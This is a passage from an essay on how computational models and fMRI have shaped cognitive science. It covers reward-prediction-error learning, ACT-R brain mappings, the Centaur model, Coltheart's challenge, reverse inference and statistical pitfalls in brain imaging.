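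Turner, Forstmann and colleagues (2017), in *Approaches to analysis in model-based cognitive neuroscience*, call modellers and imagers "traditionally nonoverlapping and non-interacting" groups. If so, few imagers can have given up modelling for scanning. Posner had made his name with reaction-time experiments, and many other psychologists who took up scanning had probably also stated their theories in words or drawn them as boxes and arrows, without ever building computational models. But some students who would have become modellers may have chosen scanning because it was more exciting.

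Computational modeling and neuroscience never fully separated. *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) already gives connectionist models an important role in cognitive neuroscience. One of the best examples is a model of reading errors. Some patients with brain damage misread "apricot" as "peach", which has a related meaning, and also misread "sympathy" as "symphony", which looks similar. Researchers had assumed that the two kinds of error came from separate injuries. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice built a network that learned to map printed words to their meanings, then damaged it in one place at a time. They found that damage in a single place produced both kinds of error.

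Modellers blamed their troubles partly on other psychologists and partly on themselves. In *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science*, McClelland (2009) says people often expect a model to copy a mental process in full, when its purpose is to find out what an idea implies. In the 1970s he suggested that the stages of a mental process overlap, each passing on partial results before it has finished. Reviewers found the idea interesting but couldn't follow it, and an editor told him to write a simulation.

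The simulation contradicted a rule for interpreting reaction times. When two changes to a task each caused a delay, and making both changes caused a delay equal to the sum of the two, psychologists concluded that the changes affected separate stages, one of which finished before the other began. In McClelland's simulation, stages that overlapped in time could produce the same sum.

Addyman and French (2012), in *Computational modeling in cognitive science*, complain that modellers each use their favourite programming language, rarely release their code, and leave researchers who don't program with almost no way to use their models. Imaging researchers had been sharing free analysis software since the 1990s, so a psychologist could pick up imaging more easily than modelling, as long as someone else paid for the scanner. The problem lasted, and in 2023 Gleeson, Crook and colleagues were still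 proposing a common format for exchanging models in *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning*.

By about 2011 some modellers and brain-imaging researchers were working together. Forstmann and Wagenmakers, in *An Introduction to Model-Based Cognitive Neuroscience*, define the joint field by a "reciprocal relationship", in which neuroscientists borrow models and modellers use brain data to test them. Two other lines of work had linked models to the brain well before then.

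### Giving each module a place

Besides its if-then rules, ACT-R has separate modules for retrieving facts from long-term memory, holding the current state of a problem, seeing, and moving the hands. From around 2000, Anderson and his colleagues proposed a brain region for each module. For example, they linked the retrieval of facts to part of the lateral prefrontal cortex and the state of the problem to part of the parietal cortex.

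To simulate a person solving *x* + 5 = 17 in their head, the model changes the equation once, to *x* = 12. For 3*x* + 5 = 17 it changes the equation twice, first to 3*x* = 12 and then to *x* = 4. If each change keeps the problem-state module busy for 0.2 seconds, the module is busy for 0.2 seconds on the first equation and 0.4 on the second. The BOLD signal is slow, but brief bursts of activity roughly add up, so the model predicts about twice as much extra signal in the parietal region for the second equation. It makes a separate prediction for every other module.

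This helps because a response time is a single number, so a model that allows too much time for remembering and too little for changing the equation can still get the total right. A scan provides a rough check on each part.

The weak point is the link between module and region. Researchers first chose the regions from experience and published studies, which leaves room for bias. *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition* (Borst, Nijboer and colleagues, including Anderson, 2015) instead used fMRI data to find the regions that matched five of the modules. On two further datasets, the new map did at least as well as the old one. This was a fair test of the map, but the method is partly circular, because finding a module's region requires a model that is already right about when the module is busy.

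### Learning from surprise

Computational models have probably had their greatest success in neuroscience with an equation about learning. Suppose that a monkey sees a light and then receives a drop of juice. The monkey has an expectation *V* of how much juice the light predicts, and the amount it receives is *r*. The reward prediction error, written δ, is the difference:

δ = *r* − *V*

The monkey then corrects its expectation by a fraction α of the error:

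new *V* = *V* + α × δ

With α = 0.5, juice on the first two trials and none on the third, the rule gives these values:

| Trial | Expected (*V*) | Received (*r*) | Error (δ) | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

The error shrinks as the juice becomes less surprising, and turns negative when the juice fails to come.

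Wolfram Schultz had been recording from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys' midbrains. Many people associated dopamine with pleasure. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly, but once the monkey had learned that a light predicted juice, they stopped responding to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing fell below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due. If the neurons signalled pleasure, they should have kept responding to the juice, which presumably tasted as good as before.

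After learning, the neurons also fired when the light came on. The rule above doesn't explain this because it treats each trial as one event. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who worked on machine learning, had developed a version that compares expectations from one moment to the next:

δ = *r* + *V* now − *V* a moment ago

Before the light comes on, the monkey expects nothing. After two trials, the light raises its expectation to 0.75, so the error at the light is 0 + 0.75 − 0 = +0.75, which is a burst. When the juice arrives, the monkey expects nothing further, so the error is only 1 + 0 − 0.75 = +0.25, and most of the burst has moved from the juice to the light.

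In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague set out this explanation in *Science*. Dayan and Montague had worked it out with Terrence Sejnowski, who directed the McDonnell-Pew centre in La Jolla. Other groups then used fMRI to look for the same signal in people. They calculated δ for every trial from each volunteer's history of choices and rewards, and found that activity in some deep brain regions, especially the striatum, rose and fell with δ. Subtracting activity during one task from activity during another could not have found this, because the task stayed the same and only the volunteer's expectation changed.

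The theory now competes with other computational models. Some dopamine neurons also respond to movement, and in 2022 a group led from San Francisco argued in *Science* that a different learning rule fits the recordings better.

It is less clear that cognitive science deserves the credit. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the simpler rule in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals, which had been the behaviourists' subject. The refined version came from computer science. The computational model that neuroscience kept here was therefore not one of the models of reasoning and language that cognitive scientists had built.

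*Revisiting the role of computational neuroimaging in the era of integrative neuroscience* (2024) recommends that researchers base their tasks on known brain mechanisms, even in purely behavioural studies, and gives dopamine's role in learning from reward as its example. This is the reverse of Gazzaniga's plan.

### Choosing between models that agree

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how people sort things into categories. According to prototype theory, a person who has seen many birds stores an average bird and compares new animals with it. According to exemplar theory, the person stores the individual birds and compares new animals with all of them.

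Both theories exist as models, which often predict people's answers about equally well once researchers have adjusted the settings. Each model calculates an object's similarity to category A and to category B. The predicted chance of answering "A" is the similarity to A divided by the sum of the two similarities. The table uses invented numbers for two objects.

| Object | Model | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Chance of "A" | Total similarity |
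|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual member of A, studied earlier | Exemplar | 1.20 | 0.40 | 75% | 1.60 |
| Unusual member of A, studied earlier | Prototype | 0.30 | 0.10 | 75% | 0.40 |
| Typical member of A, never seen | Exemplar | 0.72 | 0.08 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Typical member of A, never seen | Prototype | 1.00 | 0.11 | 90% | 1.11 |

The two models predict the same percentages, so no number of answers could tell them apart, but they predict different totals. In the exemplar model, the unusual object produces the stronger match because the person has a memory of that object, while in the prototype model, the typical object does because it is identical to the stored average. If some pattern of brain activity reflects the strength of the match, a scan can show which object produces the stronger match.

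Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love did this in 2013. Volunteers learned to sort objects into two categories, then sorted old and new objects in an fMRI scanner. The researchers fitted both models to each person's answers, and the models fit about equally well. They then compared brain activity on each trial with the strength of match each model calculated for that trial. The exemplar model corresponded more closely to the brain activity of most volunteers.

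The psychologist Max Coltheart has long doubted that imaging can decide between psychological theories, and this study is among the better answers to him. It assumes that brain activity reflects the match in the way the researchers suppose. It also compares only two theories, so a third could do better than either. But the scan would have been no use without the models. Boone and Piccinini make a similar point about cognitive neuroscience as a whole, which they say gives up the autonomy thesis but still explains thinking by the computations that neural systems perform.

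### A conference and a programme

In September 2017, researchers met in New York for the first conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of its founders, and Pamela Douglas set out the programme the following year in *Nature Neuroscience*. They argued that to learn how the brain thinks, researchers must build models that can perform the tasks people perform, then test them against both brain activity and behaviour. They thought cognitive science, neuroscience and AI each had part of what was needed. They credited Allen Newell with making the case for task-performing models in 1973.

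They were thinking mainly of deep neural networks, which descend from the connectionist models of the 1980s. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues took many networks that recognise objects in photographs and compared them with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The better a network was at recognising objects, the better its internal activity predicted the neurons' firing, although nobody had trained it to match the recordings.

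A network can predict brain activity well and still see quite differently from a person. When shown a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people mostly say "cat", while standard networks tended to say "elephant". The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argued in 2022 that predicting brain activity well is poor evidence that a network works as the brain does, and that researchers should test networks with the controlled experiments psychologists use on people. They have a point, because a network with millions of adjustable connections can predict a signal for many reasons, and only some of them would show that it works like a brain.

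### Centaur

In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published a model called Centaur in *Nature*. They started with a large language model from Meta and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Given part of a new participant's transcript, Centaur predicts what the person will do next. In nearly every experiment, it did this better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for that experiment. Its internal activity also predicted people's fMRI signals better than the original language model's did, although its extra training used only behaviour.

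Critics objected within weeks. Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory and found that it could recall 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Centaur was meant to capture human thinking, but it lacked the narrow limit that Miller described in 1956. When other researchers let Centaur make a whole run of choices by itself, instead of predicting a person's next one, its behaviour drifted away from people's. A group at Zhejiang University replaced the description of a task with an instruction to pick option A, and Centaur often still gave the answer that would have been right for the original task. This suggests that it had learned regularities in the answers without following the instructions.

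Centaur's makers can reply that they never claimed to have a finished theory, and they also showed how Centaur could help find one. They looked for choices that it predicted and a simple model missed, used these to see what the simple model lacked, and then improved the simple model. That seems the best use for Centaur. It is a working program, but nobody can yet read a theory in it the way a psychologist can read the four addition rules and disagree with one of them.

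### Scanners or machine learning?

Centaur also suggests that the older models declined because machine learning drew the modellers away, and that imaging had little to do with it. Gentner offers some evidence for this in passing. Hall, Jurafsky and Manning had counted topics in the publications of computational linguistics, where researchers write programs that process language. Since 1980 probabilistic models had become much more common there, while work on meaning had declined, much as work on knowledge representation had in cognitive science. Computational linguists did not use brain imaging, but they had statistical methods that worked better and more powerful computers to run them on.

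Faster, cheaper computers mattered a great deal. McClelland estimates that a calculation cost about four billion times less in 2008 than in 1958. He recalls that when the psychologist David Rumelhart first tried back-propagation, a way of training networks with several layers, his computer ran for hours without solving a small test problem. Rumelhart concluded that the method had failed, but about a year later he ran it overnight on a faster machine and had the answer in the morning. McClelland adds that Rumelhart would never have developed the method if he had worried about whether real neurons could carry it out.

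Hinton, who published the backpropagation method with Rumelhart in 1986, went from modelling reading in brain-damaged patients to the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the revival of neural networks in AI. *A Simple, interpretable method to identify surprising topic shifts in scientific fields* (Cheng, Foster and Lee, 2022) splits 59,384 cognitive science papers at 2012. A topic about the rivalry between symbolic and connectionist AI, with 404 papers before that year, had no clear successor afterwards. Research on knowledge and expertise fell from 18th place to 30th. Cheng, Foster and Lee think the practical success of neural networks ended the argument between symbolic and connectionist AI, "perhaps" too soon. But they also found both neuroscience and AI prominent after 2012, so their count does not favour one explanation over the other.

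Machine learning explains the decline of symbolic models better than brain imaging does. The decline began with connectionism, before most psychologists had seen a scanner, and a similar decline happened in a field that didn't use scanners. But machine learning cannot explain why so many imaging studies contained no model. That has more to do with who took up imaging and how hard it was to use somebody else's model.

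The older kinds of modelling have also survived on a smaller scale. Langley's *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* describes forty years of work within AI on systems like ACT-R, though he says its aims differ enough from the rest of AI to need separate treatment. The 23rd international conference on cognitive modelling met jointly with the 58th annual meeting of the Society for Mathematical Psychology (Hough and Sibert, 2025, *Proceedings of ICCM 2025*).

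Modelling seems to be spreading among psychologists generally. In their beginners' guide, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) said that modelling had "revolutionized psychology and neuroscience". Batra and Pleskac, in a conference abstract, call computational psychology a priority for funders, journals and hiring. All four are modellers, and none gives figures on how widely modelling is used.

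Tracking researchers' careers would provide better evidence than tracking topics. One could list the people who published computational models in psychology journals in 1985 and check where they were publishing ten and twenty years later. If machine learning drew them away, many should appear at NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, which began in 1987. If imaging did, they should appear in *NeuroImage*. A good number might still be publishing models in the same psychology journals, but with a shrinking share of their colleagues reading them.

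## How much can brain images show about how the mind works?

If brain scans gave better evidence about the mind than reaction times or computational models did, psychologists had a good scientific reason to use them, regardless of who funded the work. Some philosophers and psychologists doubted early on that scans were better evidence. They accepted that the scanners worked, but questioned what anyone could learn about thinking from a map of brain activity.

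### Fodor's carburettor

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who had long defended the autonomy thesis, raised this doubt for general readers in "Let Your Brain Alone", a 1999 essay in the London Review of Books. He agreed that it matters whether different kinds of thinking happen in different places in the brain, because if they do, they may well work in different ways. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether different kinds of thinking work differently. But Fodor could not see why it matters where those places are. To understand a car engine, he argued, you need to know that the carburettor mixes petrol with air, but not where it sits in the engine, unless you want to take it out.

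He also complained that imaging took money and graduate students away from the rest of psychology, and he suspected that the technology had begun to determine what research was done. At a dinner at an imaging centre, he kept asking how the researchers chose which tasks people would do in the scanner, and got the impression that they didn't much care.

Graham Kemp of the University of Liverpool replied that the carburettor's location doesn't explain much by itself, but that it would help to know the carburettor connects to the inlet port. A location in the brain likewise becomes informative once researchers know what else happens there and what it is connected to. Benjamin Martin Bly, a brain-imaging researcher at Fodor's university, wrote that scans could also show how regions work together. Fodor answered that he was objecting to something else, and distinguished "a scientist who has a hypothesis"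 from "one who only has a camera".

### Coltheart's challenge

Coltheart (2006), in *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?*, claimed that no imaging study had yet helped researchers choose between competing psychological theories, and he invited imagers to prove him wrong. His own work included a computer model that simulated the two routes from print to speech.

Roskies (2009), in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, sets out the rules of Coltheart's challenge. A challenger must name two theories that are purely about the mind, one predicting a pattern of brain activity and the other predicting its absence. A real study must then have found either the pattern or its absence. The result only has to favor one theory and need not be conclusive.

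The Italian lecture slides *interpretazione dati fMRI* discuss a case where brain images may help. When people concentrate on one thing, they often fail to notice another in plain view. They may never perceive it, or they may perceive it and immediately forget it. Asking them can't settle which, because they will say they saw nothing in either case. In 1999 Geraint Rees and colleagues showed volunteers a stream of pictures with strings of letters printed over them, some of them words and others random consonants. The volunteers' brains responded differently to words and consonants when they attended to the letters, but not when they attended to the pictures, as we would expect if they had never read the words.

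Coltheart objected that people take longer to name a picture when a word related in meaning is printed across it. He argued that they must be reading the word while attending to the picture, and asked why they would not do the same in Rees's experiment. This is a good reason to doubt that people never read words they aren't attending to. But naming pictures may be an easier task that leaves people some attention for the word, so the scans could still favour one theory for the situation Rees studied.

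Roskies thinks nobody could meet the challenge as Coltheart worded it. A theory that mentions only the mind's inputs, its outputs and the mental steps between them cannot predict where anything happens in the brain. The four rules for adding 24 and 38, for example, predict nothing about a scan without a bridging claim, such as the claim that activity in different regions is some evidence of different mental functions. Roskies argues that Coltheart has to accept bridging claims because he said he accepted that mental functions map onto brain structures in some systematic way.

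One of Roskies's examples is attention, which people can direct on purpose or have caught by something like a sudden flash. Carlo Umiltà had offered Coltheart two theories, one in which a single cognitive system handles both kinds of attention and one in which two separate systems do. He also cited imaging evidence of two separate brain networks. Coltheart answered that the theories were really about the brain, because Umiltà could have replaced "cognitive system" with "brain system" throughout his paper without changing anything else. Roskies replies that this replacement changes the subject, much as replacing "whales" with "octopuses" would. Given the bridging claim, two networks are a reason to believe in two cognitive systems.

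Roskies is right that brain images give some evidence about how the mind works, but how much depends on how reliably mental processes map onto brain regions. One process might use different regions on different occasions, and one region might do several jobs. Roskies herself complains that imaging researchers rarely discuss the assumption that this mapping is reliable and often treat a strong version of it as obvious.

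### One more measurement

Richard Henson (2006), a psychologist in Cambridge, thought Coltheart expected too much of a single result. In *What Has (Neuro)Psychology Told Us About the Mind (So Far)?* he argued that support for competing theories builds up over many experiments, and that brain images are one more kind of observation, like response times and errors.

He applied the same test to evidence that Coltheart trusted. Coltheart had cited four patients who had lost much of their knowledge of word meanings but could still read irregular words such as "yacht" aloud, which suggests that people don't need the meaning to read them. Henson's colleagues studied 48 patients with a similar problem and found that those who had lost more word meanings were worse at reading irregular words. Three of the 48 read normally at first but lost that ability as their illness progressed. If behavioural evidence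 is this open to dispute, it is unfair to dismiss imaging for the same fault.

His best example comes from research on recognition. People study a list of words and later pick them out from a longer list. For each word they recognise, they say whether they remember seeing it, with some detail of the moment, or just know that they did. According to one theory, both answers reflect memory strength on a single scale, and "know" marks a weaker memory than "remember". According to the other, people use two kinds of memory, recollection and familiarity. Both theories could explain how people behave.

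*Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) describes scanning people while they made these judgments. A region near the middle of the brain was more active when people remembered, and one in the right frontal lobe when they just knew. If knowing were only weak remembering, the same regions should respond to both, but less strongly to knowing. The opposite changes in the two regions suggest that two processes are at work.

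This argument would hold wherever the two regions were, so Fodor's question about location doesn't apply to it. It requires only that a process doesn't switch regions between conditions of the same experiment.

The first scan did not settle the matter. Henson's group wondered whether the frontal region was checking doubtful memories, so they ran another experiment in which people rated their confidence. The region was most active when people were unsure, whether they called the word old or new. A theory with a single kind of memory could now explain both experiments if it included a checking step. Coltheart took this as a sign that the first scan had decided nothing. Henson answered that the amended theory was a new one, which researchers could test in turn, and that later scans still favoured two kinds of memory.

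*How fMRI Can Inform Cognitive Theories* (Mather, Cacioppo and Kanwisher, 2013) describes an experiment that probably answers Coltheart best. Psychologists disagreed about whether people attend to places, to features such as movement, or to whole objects. Kathleen O'Craven, Paul Downing and Nancy Kanwisher showed people a transparent face and a transparent house in the same place, with one of them moving. Some brain regions respond much more to faces and others to houses, so activity in each region indicated how much the person was processing that object. When people attended to the movement of the house, activity also rose in the house region, although the task had nothing to do with houses. Attention to a place would have raised activity in both regions, and attention to movement alone would have raised it in neither. Brain activity therefore supported one psychological theory, that people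 attend to whole objects, over the other two.

Mather and colleagues also describe an imaging result that led to a new prediction about behaviour. Imagining the future uses the same brain networks as remembering the past, and these networks work less well in old age. Researchers therefore predicted that older people would imagine future events in less detail, and found that they did.

Few imaging studies have tested a psychological theory in a way that could have counted against it. Coltheart and Umiltà worked with Patrizio Tressoldi on *Using functional neuroimaging to test theories of cognition* (2012), which surveyed studies of cognition that eight journals had published between 2007 and 2011. They classed 89% as attempts to find where in the brain something happens and 11% as tests of a theory. In about half of the tests, by their count, the researchers claimed support for a theory without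 showing that any possible result would have counted against it. Coltheart later called this mistake the "consistency fallacy" in *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* (2013). On these figures, only about one study in eighteen avoided the mistake while testing a theory.

Mather and colleagues reply that nobody has made the same count for behavioural experiments, which may not do much better. They cite a review of 13 well-known controversies in psychology, of which only one had clearly ended, through imaging. It concerned whether people use the visual parts of the brain to form mental images, a question Stephen Kosslyn had worked on since the 1970s. His chief opponent, Zenon Pylyshyn, never accepted the outcome, though.

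### What does activity in Broca's area mean?

Henson's argument doesn't require knowing what any region does. Many imaging researchers rely on a riskier argument, called reverse inference, in which they conclude that a mental process took place because a certain region was active. In one PET study, people could punish others who had cheated them in a game. The striatum, which responds to rewards, became active when they punished someone, and the researchers concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding.

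In 2004, Russell Poldrack presented reverse inference as a way for imaging to inform psychology, in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*. Two years later, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, he calculated how strongly the evidence supported one popular reverse inference, that activity in Broca's area shows that a person is using language. The BrainMap database held 3,222 comparisons between tasks, from 749 published papers. He sorted them by whether they concerned language and whether they showed activity in a 20-millimetre cube in Broca's area.

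| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The area was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 others (8.5%). Activity there was therefore 2.3 times as common in the language comparisons as in the others. This ratio is called the Bayes factor.

Bayes' rule shows how much the evidence should change a researcher's mind. Suppose that before seeing the scan she thinks it equally likely that the task involves language and that it doesn't, so each possibility has a probability of 0.5. After she sees activity in the area, the probability of language is:

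(0.191 × 0.5) ÷ (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

The scan has raised her confidence from 50% to 69%. That corresponds to a Bayes factor below 3, which is weak evidence by a common convention. If she had started at 20% because the task didn't look like a language task, she would end at only 36%.

A smaller region would give her stronger evidence. With a 4-millimetre cube, the Bayes factor rises to 4.5, which would take her confidence from 50% to 82%. With a 40-millimetre cube, it falls to 1.7. Broca's area as researchers usually draw it has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so the usual inference is at the weaker end of this range.

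The exact numbers matter less than the method. BrainMap covered only part of the literature, and its categories were coarse. "Language", for example, includes spelling, sound, meaning and grammar, and psychologists usually want to know which of these a task involves. Poldrack thought imagers would need a much more detailed list of mental processes, drawn up by a large group of cognitive scientists. So imagers needed psychologists for this list as well as for their control tasks.

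In his later work on the problem, Poldrack stresses how often a region is active in general. In 2011 the marketing writer Martin Lindstrom argued in the *New York Times* that people love their iPhones. His evidence was that the sound of one ringing activated the insula, which he linked to love. Poldrack and other neuroscientists objected that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies.

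Combining a scan with behavioural evidence can help. Joshua Greene and colleagues found that regions they associated with emotion were more active when people considered pushing a man off a bridge to save several others than when they considered less personal dilemmas. People who approved of the push also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome an emotion. The response times seemed to give the reverse inference good independent support, but in 2009 a group that included Coltheart reanalysed them and found that a few dilemmas, in which almost everybody rejected the proposed action, had produced the difference.

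Reaction times have the same weakness, as Poldrack points out. A slow answer can have many causes, and psychologists have to infer the mental process from it. They have just had longer to learn which of these inferences fail.

### Why people differ

All these arguments assume that the images are accurate. Some of the best-known doubts about their accuracy concern studies that link differences between people's brains to differences in their personality or ability. An ordinary task contrast instead compares the same people doing two tasks, such as finding verbs and reading nouns.

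In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) examined studies of the first kind, many of which reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. They thought such figures were too high to be possible, because noise in two measures limits how strongly they can correlate. They estimated reliability, the agreement between repeated measurements of the same person on a scale from 0 to 1, at roughly 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if personality and brain activity matched perfectly, the highest correlation one should expect is √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75.

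They asked the researchers who wrote 55 articles how they had arrived at these numbers. More than half said they had calculated a correlation at every spot in the brain, kept the spots where it passed a threshold, and reported the average of those spots. This guarantees a high number. With 16 volunteers, chance alone produces a correlation of 0.8 or stronger, in one direction or the other, in about 2 of every 10,000 tests. In 50,000 tests it would produce about ten such spots, and a researcher who reported only those would report a correlation above 0.8 between unrelated things.

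In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Matthew Lieberman, Elliot Berkman and Tor Wager replied that searching the whole brain is a valid way to find where a correlation exists, and that researchers then plot the result only to describe it. They estimated from Vul's survey that the correlations were inflated by about 0.12. Nichols and Poline, in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), called the argument overstated and its main points familiar to imagers. *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion”* (2009) described the problem as an ordinary selection bias that isn't peculiar to fMRI.

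A correlation can be real even if its published size is too large, so Vul's group went too far in calling many of the findings spurious. But the findings were impressive because of their published size, and a bias that statisticians know well is still a problem if half the authors let it into their results.

The ceiling on the correlations one should expect may also be lower than Vul's group assumed. In 2020 Maxwell Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 experiments that had repeated task fMRI on the same people, and found an average reliability of about 0.4. With that figure, the ceiling is about 0.57.

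Scott Marek, Brenden Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) then measured how strongly many features of brain structure and activity correlate with measures of mental ability and mental health, using about 50,000 people from three large datasets. The median correlation was 0.01, and only the top 1% were stronger than 0.06. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 four times out of five takes about 2,200 people, even when testing only one spot in the brain. The typical imaging study had about 25. With so few people, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 where almost none exists. Because journals prefer positive results, the studies that get published tend to be those that found a strong correlation by chance.

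Tamas Spisak, Ulrike Bingel and Tor Wager replied in 2023 that methods which combine signals from the whole brain to predict a trait can give repeatable results for at least some traits with 75 to 500 people. Longer scans also help. In 2025 Leon Ooi, Thomas Yeo and colleagues reported that scanning each person for 30 minutes is on average the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy, and saves 22% compared with the common 10-minute scan. The remedy is expensive but feasible, and this part of the field has begun to design its studies around it.

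Marek's group said that small samples can be enough to find which regions a task activates, because the effects are larger than in studies of differences between people and each volunteer is compared with themselves. A task that activates the same region in almost everyone is ideal for comparing brain activity between conditions, but that consistency makes it a poor way to tell people apart.

### Ordinary contrasts

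One problem with task contrasts is that they test thousands of spots in the brain, so some can appear active by chance. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. When they didn't correct for the number of tests, they found "activity" in its brain.

Correcting each spot strictly can miss real effects, so most researchers look for patches instead. They keep every spot that passes a fairly lenient threshold, then test whether any group of touching spots is bigger than chance would produce. The reasoning, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, is that neighbouring spots tend to behave alike, and that two neighbours are less likely than a single spot to pass by accident.

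To test this method, Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson (2016) took scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They made up timings for tasks that nobody had performed, drew random groups of people, and ran almost three million analyses with the three most popular software packages. Any task effect they found had to be false. The packages were supposed to report a false effect in 5% of analyses, but tests for patches of activity did so in up to 70%. Tests of single spots did not have this problem.

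The packages had wrongly assumed that the similarity between neighbouring spots in real brains fades with distance in a simple way. The error matters most with a lenient first threshold. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a reply from the makers of one of the packages, argues that patch tests fail only with a lenient threshold, and that specialists already knew this. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, pointed out that the results also depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers convert their images before analysis.

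Newspapers reported that 40,000 studies might be wrong, a figure from the original paper that its authors soon withdrew. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 had used the worst combination of settings. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) put the share at at least a tenth of all fMRI studies. Even in those studies, a large patch that many laboratories have found is probably real. The findings at risk are small patches reported by only one study, which are also the ones that tempt people into an unplanned reverse inference.

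*An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* covered 388 studies and found that practice had improved somewhat. Far fewer studies reported uncorrected results than in earlier surveys, one of which had found them in 41% of studies. Of the 270 studies that tested patches, 142 (about 53%) still used a lenient threshold or didn't say which one they had used, down from 61% before. Most users of the FSL software package had kept its lenient default setting. The median sample size was 33 participants, up from 28.5 in 2015.

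Researchers who set the threshold properly still have to make many other choices in their analysis. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, Tom Schonberg and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same fMRI data, from 108 people who accepted or refused gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a particular region fell as the possible loss grew. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis 84% of teams found an effect, for three others only about 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. Researchers who bet on the results in advance greatly overestimated how many teams would find an effect, even when they had analysed the data themselves.

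This is probably the most worrying result for ordinary contrasts, because 108 people is a large sample and the teams were competent. But the teams disagreed less than it seems. Many of their maps were very similar before they applied their thresholds, and the organisers found consistent activity when they combined the maps statistically. Paul Taylor and colleagues argued in 2023 that much of the disagreement comes from hiding everything below the threshold, because two teams with almost the same result can end up on opposite sides of it. They recommend fading weaker results instead of deleting them.

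Some problems come from the signal itself, and better analysis can't fix them. In late 2025, Samira Epp, Valentin Riedl and colleagues reported measuring oxygen use alongside the BOLD signal while people did tasks that included mental arithmetic. At about 40% of the spots where the BOLD signal changed, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction, so a brighter image there may not mean more active neurons.

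If other laboratories confirm this, a contrast will still show that something differed between two tasks, but it will be more difficult to conclude that the region was working harder. That matters a good deal for predictions like ACT-R's about how busy each module is. Henson's kind of argument should be less affected, though it would also be weaker if the link between neurons and blood flow varied from one region to another.

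Researchers have also begun to set up the kind of contest that Coltheart asked for. According to *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception*, the existence of several competing theories of consciousness makes it hard for the field to agree on one account. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two of them in *Nature*. Supporters of each theory had agreed beforehand on what it predicted, and teams with no stake in either recorded brain activity from 256 people using fMRI and other methods. Some of each theory's main predictions were wrong. Coltheart could object that both theories are partly about the brain, so they don't meet his terms. But the study avoids the consistency fallacy, because its results could have contradicted either theory and partly contradicted both.

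### Brain words and brain pictures

Neuroscience may also persuade people more than its evidence warrants. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of real psychological findings, each with an explanation. Some explanations were good, and others only restated the finding. Half also contained a remark about the brain that explained nothing. For example, one finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The added remark was that scans had shown this to involve frontal lobe circuits known to play a part in self-knowledge.

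Members of the public could tell good explanations from bad ones, but they found the bad ones much more satisfying with the irrelevant remark, which raised the average rating of a bad explanation from below neutral to slightly above it.

In the same year David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that students rated the reasoning in short science articles higher when the articles came with a picture of a brain instead of a bar chart. This became a popular explanation for the success of imaging. Robert Michael, Maryanne Garry and colleagues tried to build on the finding and failed, so they repeated the experiment ten times, with nearly 2,000 people. In 2013 they combined their results with the original ones and found that the picture made little or no difference. Cayce Hook and Martha Farah tested almost a thousand people and didn't find an effect either.

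The effect of neuroscience wording has held up better than the effect of brain pictures. In four experiments published in 2015, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more appealing, and that adding a brain picture did not increase the appeal further. Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin (2024) pooled 60 experiments and found a small but clear effect overall, which was stronger for text than for pictures. It was also stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing something was or acted as jurors.

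Part of the attraction of irrelevant neuroscience seems to be that it appeals to a more basic science. In 2016 Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor ran a similar test with other sciences, for example by adding irrelevant chemistry to an explanation in biology, and people liked those additions too. The effect was largest for neuroscience added to psychology, though.

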